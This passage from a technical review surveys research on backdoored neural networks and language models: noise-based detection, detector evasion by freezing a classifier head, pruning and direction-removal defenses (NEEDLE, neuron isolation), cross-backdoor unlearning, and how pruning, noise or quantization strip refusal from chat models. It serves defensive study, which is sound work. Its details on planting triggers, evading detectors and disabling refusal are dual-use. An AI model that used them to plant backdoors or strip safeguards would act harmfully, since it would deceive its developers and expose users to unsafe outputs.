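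In some of the networks, the backdoor raised the target's bias more noticeably than its weights. Biases are part of the bounded remainder in the proof, so they have no influence at very large σ. A backdoor that relied mainly on a bias might therefore be visible at moderate noise but not at high noise.

The strength of the collapse also depends on the network's depth and type. Among convolutional networks with the same BadNets attack, the collapse was stronger in deeper networks. It was weaker in DeiT, a vision transformer, whose answers at first concentrated on the target class as the noise increased, but then partly spread out again. Ren and colleagues suggest that poisoned features distort only part of a transformer's internal space. Their proof covers plain ReLU networks, so it doesn't show how a transformer should behave. An auditor who tested a transformer only at very high noise could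 miss the backdoor, so it would be better to test a range of noise levels.

### Escape noise and random labels

When the noise is small, the network's output still depends on the image, and the same procedure measures how secure each answer is. Ren and colleagues define an image's *escape noise* as the smallest σ at which the network gives its original answer in no more than half of the runs. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing shares of random labels and found that average escape noise fell steadily as the share rose. They found the same result with two other combinations of dataset and architecture. This agrees with an earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that networks trained on shuffled labels withstand ablation and activation noise less well.

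Escape noise also varied between images in a single network. A typical picture of a horse kept its label at σ = 0.2, while the network began to label an unusual one "bird" or "airplane". On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with low escape noise tended to have high *memorization scores*. An image's memorization score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it was left out of training. Computing this score requires training many networks, whereas measuring escape noise requires only one. As with ablation, though, the fragile answers can include correct labels for rare images.

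The measure doesn't merely track confidence. During training, the network's average confidence rose while escape noise stayed about the same.

When Ren and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with noise in the weights or in the input image, they found no consistent relation between the noise's effect and the share of random labels. For weight noise, this may be partly because they added noise of the same size to every weight, without the adjustment for weight size that Neyshabur and colleagues needed.

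Unscaled activation noise has a similar weakness. In the earlier two-weight example, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same outputs. Noise of size σ after the first unit changes the output by σ in the first network and by 0.1σ in the second. The second network therefore has ten times the escape noise, even though the same rescaling made it look more fragile under weight noise. Escape noise is safest for comparing networks with the same design and training recipe, as in these experiments.

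### Where to put the noise

Damage can reveal different things depending on where an auditor applies it. Ren and colleagues tested this by removing all the pictures of one CIFAR-10 class and giving its label to half the pictures of another, so that both labels described the same kind of image. Increasing activation noise steadily shifted predictions from one label to the other, while input noise and weight noise caused no consistent shift.

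One reason is that changes to an image can produce only some patterns of activity. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a layer has 65,536 units, small changes to the image can move its activations in at most 3,072 independent directions, while noise inside the layer can move them in all 65,536.

In Ren and colleagues' tests on ten backdoored CIFAR-100 networks, large input noise made the answers independent of the image but did not concentrate them on the attacker's class. This seems to contradict Erichson and colleagues' finding that the attacker's class acts as a sink for noisy images. Ren and colleagues clipped noisy pixels to the normal range, so adding more noise eventually only turns pixels black or white, whereas Erichson and colleagues tested noise up to σ = 100. The attacks and networks also differed, and nobody appears to have tested which difference explains the conflicting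 results.

Random weight noise did not expose the target either. Wu and Wang did expose it by changing weights and biases, but they searched for the most harmful combination of changes, which random noise is very unlikely to produce.

HTell, the detector introduced in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), feeds random numbers directly into a classifier's *head*, the final part that turns features into class scores. It flags the network if one class receives too much of the probability. An attacker can evade it by training a clean network, freezing its head and then planting the backdoor in the other layers. This cut the detection rate to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on GTSRB. Feeding in the random numbers one block earlier brought the rate back up to 92% and 89%.

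### Classes that attract noise for innocent reasons

Perturbing a clean network can also shift its predictions toward one class, so such a shift is not enough to prove an attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, switched off random units while networks classified images. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, about 60% of the training images whose predicted label changed moved to class 3, "cat". The predictions of Wu and Wang's clean network also drifted toward class 3 under their perturbation.

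Backdoors did strengthen the preference. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Li, Chen and colleagues poisoned, almost all the clean images that changed label moved to the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, however, most moved to a class other than the target, so an auditor would have named the wrong class. Cats were also the target in three of the five backdoored ResNets in the CIFAR-10 titration experiment. The other two had different targets and still scored at least 93.6%, so a natural preference for cats can't explain their scores.

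Networks can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, like the natural trojans described earlier. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that all trained networks contain directions in their activations that an attacker could exploit as backdoors. A test that found such a direction would reveal a real weakness, but it wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the network.

False-alarm rates are therefore essential, but neither Erichson and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues report one. *BAN* flagged none of 60 clean CIFAR-10 networks, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. Three other methods flagged between 9 and 20 of the same 60. One of them, Unicorn, had flagged every network until Xu, Liu and colleagues changed its default settings.

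In the largest test, HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.1%). A rival method, BARBIE, flagged 59% of a smaller set of 232 clean networks. At HTell's error rates, if 1% of the networks in circulation had a backdoor, about a third of the networks it flagged would be backdoored.

Even that figure depends on the networks in circulation resembling those in the test. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the type of noise and the threshold for each architecture, and they warn that making these choices is difficult for new architectures. For VGG16, the wrong type of noise lowered detection from 98.7% to 75.0% and raised false alarms from zero to 12.5%.

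A damage test can also fail completely when an attack breaks the test's assumptions. Randomized channel shuffling relies on only a few filters representing the trigger. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) reports that this method had an AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing, on networks prepared for an attack that uses unlearning.

### More than one target

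Looking for a dominant class makes sense only if the backdoor has a single target. In an *all-to-all* attack, such as the earlier one on spoken digits, the trigger makes the network assign inputs from each class to a different class. If damage activates all these mappings equally, no class stands out, and the entropy of the network's answers could be as high as in a clean network.

Neuron sensitivity doesn't depend on a single target in the same way. Adversarial neuron pruning removed the all-to-all version of Input-Aware in the table above. *BAN* handles all-to-all attacks by examining each original class's predictions separately, which requires labeled clean images.

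HTell's usual rule doesn't work for all-to-all backdoors, so Yu, Yin and colleagues compare a network's whole pattern of responses with the average pattern of clean networks. This variant detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean networks. For clean-label attacks, which also may not produce a single peak, it detected 98% and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean networks. The comparison requires clean networks of the same kind, and the auditor can no longer use the result to identify which class the attacker chose.

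All these tests also need a fixed list of possible outputs. To test networks that locate objects in pictures, Yu, Yin and colleagues had to count the boxes the network drew in response to noise instead of comparing class probabilities. A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, but its backdoor may produce a whole passage or a change in behavior that can be worded in many ways. Noise that made such a model repeat one common word would not reveal what the attacker wanted it to do.

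## Backdoors in language models

A backdoor can make a language model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, add a secret line to a computer program, or answer dangerous requests that it normally declines. These behaviors don't come from a fixed list of labels, so researchers need a rule for recognizing them before they can measure attack success. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) usually counts an attack as successful if the response contains a keyword such as "stupid" or "will not". Ordinary answers sometimes contain these words too. The paper's backdoored models met the rule on up to 4.5% of prompts *without* a trigger, so an attack success rate of 3% after a repair may mean that the backdoor is completely gone.

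Backdoor triggers vary as much as outputs do. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that activate only when one phrase appears in the user's message and another in the developer's instructions. Other backdoors respond to a topic, whatever the wording.

Attackers can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on poisoned examples, by editing its weights directly, or by adding poisoned text to the data for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, and that backdoors can survive later safety training.

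### Pruning neurons with a substitute trigger

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, instead look for neurons whose activation changes when a trigger is present. They studied chat models in which the trigger unlocks answers to harmful requests. The defender doesn't have the attacker's trigger, so the method searches for a substitute:

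1. Put three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests.
2. Use gradients to find replacement tokens that bring the model's output closer to its output on harmless requests. Repeat many times.
3. Keep the resulting string if it draws harmful answers often enough.
4. Compare each MLP neuron's average activation with the string to its average on ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless. Mark neurons that rise sharply or change sign.
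5. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a small factor.

Under the Llama-2 settings, a positive activation has to rise by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A rise from 4 to 5.5 meets both conditions, but a rise from 8 to 9.5 fails the second because it is only 19%.

The table gives attack success with the attackers' original triggers, averaged over four attacks.

| Model | No defense | Ordinary pruning | 4-bit quantization | Critical neuron isolation pruning |
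|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4% | 20.9% | 70.7% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 37.0% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 32.5% | 55.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 67.0% | 0.2% |

The method altered about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, the method lowered the attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

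Ordinary compression was a much worse remedy. Quantization left most of the attacks working, and pruning noticeably harmed the Llama and Qwen models' performance. An attack counts as successful here if the model gives a harmful answer, so a model that can no longer write a useful answer also looks repaired. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring clean and backdoor behavior on the same task. In one experiment, they applied Wanda to a Llama-3 model that labels texts by emotion and has a topic-based backdoor. Attack success fell from 98.8% to 59.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 40.7%. The normal behavior declined proportionally more than the backdoor, so an auditor who expected the backdoor to fail first would have been wrong.

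The neurons that Li and colleagues marked aren't dormant either, and evidently contribute to ordinary tasks. When the multiplying factor was reduced to about zero, attack success stayed low but coding and conversation scores collapsed. A factor of 0.1 stopped most attacks and preserved these abilities, so the repair succeeds by weakening the neurons without deleting them. (The paper's stated default is 0.1, but its listed settings include 0.01.)

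This method comes closest to diagnosing an unknown backdoor, but finding a string that works doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. Li and colleagues adapted their search from GCG, an algorithm for finding strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests. The strings they found were mostly gibberish with little relation to the planted triggers. The main experiments cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often the search succeeds on clean ones. Li and colleagues also kept only strings that worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, a cutoff that a defender without that trigger couldn't calculate.

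Weakening neurons chosen with the substitute triggers also disabled the original triggers, so the two depend on some of the same neurons. Those neurons might belong to the backdoor, or to a more general mechanism by which any successful attack makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless. In the later layers of Llama-2, harmful requests with a trigger produced activations closer to those of harmless requests than to those of the same requests without a trigger, which is compatible with both explanations.

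### Removing one direction from the weights

NEEDLE, a method by Kim and colleagues, removes a known backdoor without further training or a clean copy of the model. They assume that the defender already knows the trigger and how to insert it, so the method can't find an unknown backdoor.

The method runs 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger and averages the activations over each response. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives a backdoor direction b of length 1 for each layer. If W is a weight matrix that writes to the model's running total, the simplest edit, called *weight orthogonalization*, is

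W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Since bᵀW′ = 0, the edited matrix can't add anything along the backdoor direction, whatever the input. NEEDLE uses a modified edit that also leaves four directions associated with refusal unchanged. If R holds those four directions, then

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

The vector u is the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions. NEEDLE applies this edit to layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting small changes in the refusal signal as it goes.

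In a two-dimensional example, let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a layer's output is (5, 0), which is pure refusal. The simple edit changes the output to (3.2, −2.4), so the model loses 36% of its refusal signal even though no trigger was present. The protected edit changes it to (5, −3.75), which keeps the refusal signal intact and reduces the output along the backdoor direction to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0.

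Kim and colleagues tested three planted behaviors in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake secret key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a phrase stating the current year. The table compares NEEDLE with fine-tuning on 100 ordinary prompts that contain the trigger but are paired with normal answers. Before any defense, every attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

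| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| secret key, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| secret key, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

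NEEDLE has a better average than fine-tuning, but only because of the secret-key attacks. For these, it estimated the backdoor direction from coding prompts, while fine-tuning used the same general prompts as for the other attacks. A fairer comparison would have included coding prompts in both. NEEDLE disturbed the models less. Their benchmark scores fell by an average of 0.5% in Gemma and 0.7% in Qwen, and their predictions on clean prompts changed much less than after fine-tuning. It also reduced the insult attack's success rate from 100% to 0.5% in Gemma-3-12B.

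The effect of this kind of targeted damage depends heavily on where researchers measure the direction. When Kim and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt instead of across the whole response, the insult backdoor in Gemma still worked 100% of the time after they removed the direction. An auditor who measured it there could have concluded that the backdoor was extremely robust.

### The overlap with refusal

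Removing only the backdoor direction made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The table shows this for Gemma with the insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic".

| Edit | Attack success | Benchmark performance lost | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the backdoor direction | 5.5% | 0.3% | 14.0 points |
| same, but protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.7% | 11.6 points |
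| NEEDLE, which protects four | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 points |

In Qwen, harmful responses rose by 12.8 points after the simple edit and by 4.0 after NEEDLE. Benchmark scores hardly changed in any of these cases, so an auditor who tested only general ability would have missed the loss of safety.

The reason is that the backdoor and refusal directions overlap. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap as a cosine similarity, which is 0 if the backdoor direction is perpendicular to all the refusal directions and 1 if it lies entirely within their span.

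| Backdoor | Overlap with the main refusal direction (Gemma, Qwen) | Overlap with all four (Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| secret key | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.17 |
| insult | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.59 |
| refusal | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.86 |

These models' activations have 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction would overlap with four others by only about 0.04. Removing the four directions from one layer of Gemma cut refusals on a set of harmful requests from 95% to 18%, while removing random directions of equal strength cut them only to between 56% and 81%.

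A backdoor that makes the model refuse requests predictably shares directions with refusal. The insult backdoor may overlap with refusal because responding with an insult instead of an answer is also a way of not complying. The secret-key backdoor overlaps much less, so the amount of overlap depends on the planted behavior.

The rise in harmful responses may overstate the effect. In later experiments, Kim and colleagues added safe refusals to the training data because the models could otherwise respond with the insult to harmful requests that had no trigger, which would distort the safety score. The models in the first table were trained without these examples, so some of the rise could come from harmful requests that they had previously met with an insult and now answered. In one Qwen model, removing the insult backdoor lowered harmful responses by 28.5 points, which also suggests that the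 starting scores were abnormal. Still, protecting the refusal directions more than halved the rise in both models, which suggests that the overlap accounts for much of it.

In these results, damage aimed at the backdoor also harmed a behavior that the developers wanted. This makes it less likely that a backdoor is a separate, fragile part that an auditor could remove without affecting other behavior. By the same geometry, damage aimed at refusal should weaken some backdoors, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this. If both behaviors failed under the same damage, an auditor couldn't tell from the order of failure which one an attacker had planted.

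A backdoor can also use other parts of the network that serve normal behavior. Bouger and colleagues cite an analysis of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers planted triggers that switch the output language. In that analysis, the attention heads that respond to a trigger largely overlap with those that normally represent the output language.

### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

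If backdoors rely on the same mechanisms, removing a known one might also disable an unknown one. Bouger and colleagues tested this in six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They planted up to eight backdoors in each model, each triggered by three unusual words. Each backdoor had one of eight effects: switching the output to French or German, making its tone positive or negative, changing it to capitals or lower case, or producing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Planting each backdoor took roughly 500 poisoned examples.

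Training the model on about 200 examples of text that contained one backdoor's trigger but continued normally was enough to unlearn that backdoor. The other seven backdoors were then tested. In a control experiment, giving backdoored models the same training without any triggers left the backdoors working.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and unlearning the other kinds left them almost fully effective.

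Gaperon is the most realistic test because its French and German triggers date from pretraining. Bouger and colleagues planted the other backdoors later, and unlearning the lower-case one weakened the two older ones. As a defense, they propose that developers plant and then unlearn their own backdoors, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker left.

To explain when this works, they compared how much each attention head and MLP layer changed during unlearning. Suppose that, on inputs containing the French trigger, directly removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. Attacks tended to succeed less often after unlearning when this distance was smaller, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon. The measure compares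 only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could score as similar while pushing activations in different directions. Computing it also requires the unknown backdoor's trigger, so a defender couldn't use it to check whether the unlearning had worked.

The main weakness is that all eight triggers have the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore three strange words in a row. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, while unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They had chosen a pair that affected each other only weakly to begin with, so this test doesn't settle whether the models learned to ignore that form.

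Unlearning did little damage to general ability, but the training that planted the backdoors did more. That training lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 74.7% to 70.0%, and unlearning lowered it by at most another half a point. Bouger and colleagues attribute the first drop to the extra training text, not to the backdoors. A developer who used the defense on a finished model might still lose some general ability. The method also doesn't show whether an attacker had planted a backdoor, since a defender would see the same result either way.

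Even when the trigger is known, unlearning can reduce a backdoor's attack success rate to zero while the trigger still influences the model. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) examines *gradient ascent*, which unlearns a backdoor by raising the loss on the attacker's label. In a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, making "positive" less likely on triggered text necessarily makes "negative" more likely. A trigger that used to turn every review positive may then turn them all negative, with an attack success rate of 0%. The paper's own method trains the model to give the same output probabilities with and without the trigger. It requires a known or reconstructed trigger and was tested on text classifiers, where a flipped label is easy to see, whereas in open-ended text the trigger's new effect could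 be almost anything.

### Weight tests and trigger reconstruction

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran the TrojAI program's competitions on many kinds of models, including language models, and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Some teams looked for backdoors with *weight analysis*, which searches the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. Others used *trigger inversion*, which tries to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor from the model itself.

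Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially on larger models.

A backdoor of a given size is harder to find by weight analysis in a larger network. Suppose a backdoor shifts 10,000 weights by one standard deviation and a detector averages all the weights. In a network with a million weights, the average moves by ten times its normal sampling error. In one with 7 billion weights, it moves by about 0.12 times that error, which is far too little to notice.

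Backdoors are easier to detect when we know what the model looked like before the attack. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that is trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and was among those tested on TrojAI's data. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, then sorts the numbers in each weight matrix, because the order of units in a network is arbitrary. Sorting makes the lists (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) identical. The detector works without the trigger, but it needs many clean and backdoored models to learn from, and these are expensive to produce at the size of a modern language model.

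To use trigger inversion on a ten-class image classifier, a defender can search for a trigger for each class in turn. With a language model, the defender has to guess what the backdoor does before searching for an input that causes it. Li and colleagues could run their search because they assumed that the backdoor unlocks harmful answers. The same search wouldn't target a trigger that makes a model insert a secret key into code. The search space is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. If the trigger is a topic or a conversational context, it may have no fixed wording to find. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. They also regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

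Chen and colleagues' newer weight test needs the original base model but not the trigger. They fine-tune pairs of models from that base, one clean and one backdoored, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. They average these differences over several attacks to get a prototype of how a backdoor changes the weights. They then measure how strongly a suspect model's weight changes from the base align with this prototype.

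Models backdoored by direct editing had an average signal of 2.11, against 0.49 for clean fine-tuned models. Models backdoored with poisoned data averaged 0.54, well within the clean models' spread of ±0.15. They were easier to distinguish in the MLP layers alone, where they averaged 0.51 against 0.40 for the clean models, whose spread was less than 0.01. This is promising as a diagnosis, but Chen and colleagues don't turn it into a detector with a measured false-alarm rate.

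They mainly use the prototype to remove backdoors, by weakening the parts of the suspect model's changes that match it. In the emotion-labeling model that Wanda had badly damaged, this lowered attack success to 11.7% and kept clean accuracy at 86.1%. They report that the method also left models without a backdoor stable. The clean half of each training pair was essential. When they built the prototype from the backdoored models alone, attack success in another emotion-labeling model fell to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 6%.

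## Refusal and misalignment under weight damage

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually in a late stage of training that changes the weights only a little. Refusal can weaken when a defender removes a backdoor direction that overlaps with it. Researchers have also damaged refusal directly, and it is now the best-studied example of how a trained disposition responds to damage.

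The *compliance rate* is the share of a set of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Most papers on refusal call it the attack success rate, a term also used for backdoors. Many studies count an answer as compliance if it lacks a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Under this rule, a model too damaged to write a sentence counts as fully compliant, so a high rate is evidence about refusal only if the text is still fluent.

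### The weights behind refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama-2 chat models, now several generations old, for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact 7B model.

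The fall in accuracy from 58% to 50% is more serious than it looks. Three of the tasks have two options and three have four, so guessing would score 37.5% on average, and the model lost about 39% of its above-chance accuracy. A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that refusal was brittle. When Wei and colleagues removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights, the compliance rate rose to 71% and accuracy was still 58%.

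Refusal and general ability shared some weights. Removing the weights most important for refusal, including those that general ability also depended on, cut accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing.

Keeping the important weights fixed also did little to protect refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can accidentally weaken refusal, and in one such experiment the compliance rate reached 91%. It still reached 85% with two thirds of the weights frozen, so changes to the remaining weights were evidently enough to bypass the refusal mechanism.

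### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured what random changes to the weights do to refusal. They calculated

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here θ is the trained weights, S is the compliance rate, and d is a random direction, scaled in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. An α of 0.1 therefore changes each layer's weights by 10% of their length. The experiments used 80 harmful requests and varied α between −0.5 and 0.5 in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

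In all four models, small weight changes left refusal intact, but beyond a certain distance the compliance rate rose almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal holds the *safety basin*. It was wider in Llama-2 13B than in Llama-2 7B. A separate classifier of harmful text gave the same basin shape as the search for refusal phrases, so the shape doesn't depend on that scoring rule.

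The damaged models usually stayed fluent after they stopped refusing. Perplexity in Llama-2-7B-chat remained low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but also began to answer a request about computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused that request but wrongly objected that the arithmetic problem was unclear. These are single answers, but they illustrate how, under two random changes of equal size, either refusal or ordinary question answering can fail first.

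To compare models, Peng and colleagues use a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), over the sampled points where S(α) is below 100

If the compliance rates at five points are 0%, 0%, 10%, 30% and 100%, the formula excludes the last point and the score is (100 + 100 + 90 + 70)/4 = 90. Read literally, the formula measures the depth of the basin and largely ignores its width. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, and so would a model with the same cutoff at α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately.

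They also propose using VISAGE to predict how well refusal will survive fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B, another chat model, scored 73.3. After identical fine-tuning on harmful examples, both models had compliance rates of at least 85%, and Vicuna's was only one to four percentage points higher.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Removing it lowered the score of one Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8. Auditors using different system prompts could therefore disagree about how much damage the same model's refusal tolerates.

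### Typical directions and the worst direction

Wei and colleagues found that targeted damage to the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat easily destroyed refusal, while Peng and colleagues found that refusal in the same model withstood small random changes. These results are compatible because the two groups used different kinds of damage.

A rough calculation helps explain the difference. Setting 3% of the weights to zero changes the weight vector by about 17% of its length (√0.03), if the removed weights are of typical size. A random change is spread over all directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, only about 1/84,000 of the random change's length typically lies along any one direction chosen in advance, so it barely shifts the weights along the few directions that refusal depends on.

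Removing 10% of the weights at random changes the weight vector by √0.1, or about 32%, of its total length, which is more than the change at which Llama-2 began to answer the request about viruses. Wei and colleagues found that random removal on this scale noticeably weakened refusal but also pushed general accuracy below 50%.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared weight changes of equal length in random and worst-case directions in newer models. They found basins, regions where performance stays nearly constant, along random directions. But refusal, mathematics, coding and general knowledge all collapsed at the smallest step they tested along the most harmful direction their search could find.

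Researchers used a statistical test to conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave refusal in Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Such a claim can rest on as few as 44 random directions, because if 10% of directions caused a failure, all 44 would pass less than 1% of the time. But the test can't rule out rare harmful directions, which an attacker would look for.

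Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. Suppose that copies of a model with weight noise of standard deviation σ refuse with average probability p. After any further weight change of length d, the noisy copies still refuse with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, values they use for Qwen2.5-7B, a change of length 0.003 leaves at least 61% and one of length 0.006 leaves at least 24%. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of weights, or about 250 for 7 billion weights. The guarantee therefore covers only changes tens of thousands of times shorter than the random ones that the model withstands.

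Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst possible. Chen and colleagues tested three such directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Moving toward the developer's later version of the model preserved refusal about as well as moving in a random direction. Moving in the direction of fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset gave a narrower basin. Moving in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples made refusal collapse quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

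To study this unevenness in Llama-2, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*AsFT*, 2026) subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to get an "alignment direction". The model still refused harmful requests after large movements along this direction, but only after small ones along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty on weight changes outside the alignment direction. Across training sets with 0 to 20% harmful examples, an average of 4.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and task accuracy was about the same.

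Yang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They treat changes at right angles to the alignment direction as dangerous, but by their own measurements, random directions are also almost at right angles to it, and refusal tolerates changes in those directions fairly well. The penalty may work partly by keeping the overall change small.

### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues concluded that basins were unique to safety, because scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually as Llama-2's weights were perturbed. Chen and colleagues later contradicted this by finding basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well. These basins were larger and more distinct in bigger models, while the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a smooth landscape.

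The basins for basic language ability, coding and refusal, all behaviors the developers wanted, varied in relative width between models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal basin was about as wide as the one for basic language ability, and the coding basin was narrower. In a Mistral model of similar size, the refusal basin was much narrower than the one for basic ability. As weight noise increases, we should therefore expect coding to fail before refusal in the first two models, but refusal to fail early in the third.

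The sharp edge of a basin comes partly from scoring each answer as right or wrong. Suppose the logit for the first word of a refusal is 4.5 higher than the logit for the first word of a harmful answer, and each step of damage lowers this margin by 1. A model that always picks the more likely word refuses for four steps and complies at the fifth, even though the margin fell steadily. Chen and colleagues found smooth landscapes when they scored likelihoods instead of answers. They argue that thresholds are only part of the explanation, because within a basin the wording of answers often changed while the answers stayed correct. An audit would still do better to record the probability of refusing, which can reveal a decline before the first failure.

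### Quantization and noise

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how three common kinds of damage affect refusal and general ability in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored the model's answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, using HarmBench's own classifier, the safety classifier Llama Guard, and a check for a refusal phrase at the start of each answer. They measured general ability as average accuracy over 11 tasks.

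| Damage | General accuracy | Harmful (HarmBench classifier) | Harmful (Llama Guard) | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| weight noise, weakest | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| weight noise, strongest | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
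| activation noise, weakest | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| activation noise, second strongest | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| activation noise, strongest | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Storing the weights in 4 bits roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, from 11% to 21% of the requests by the HarmBench classifier, while general accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Refusal was therefore more sensitive than general accuracy, but the model still avoided harmful answers to most of the requests.

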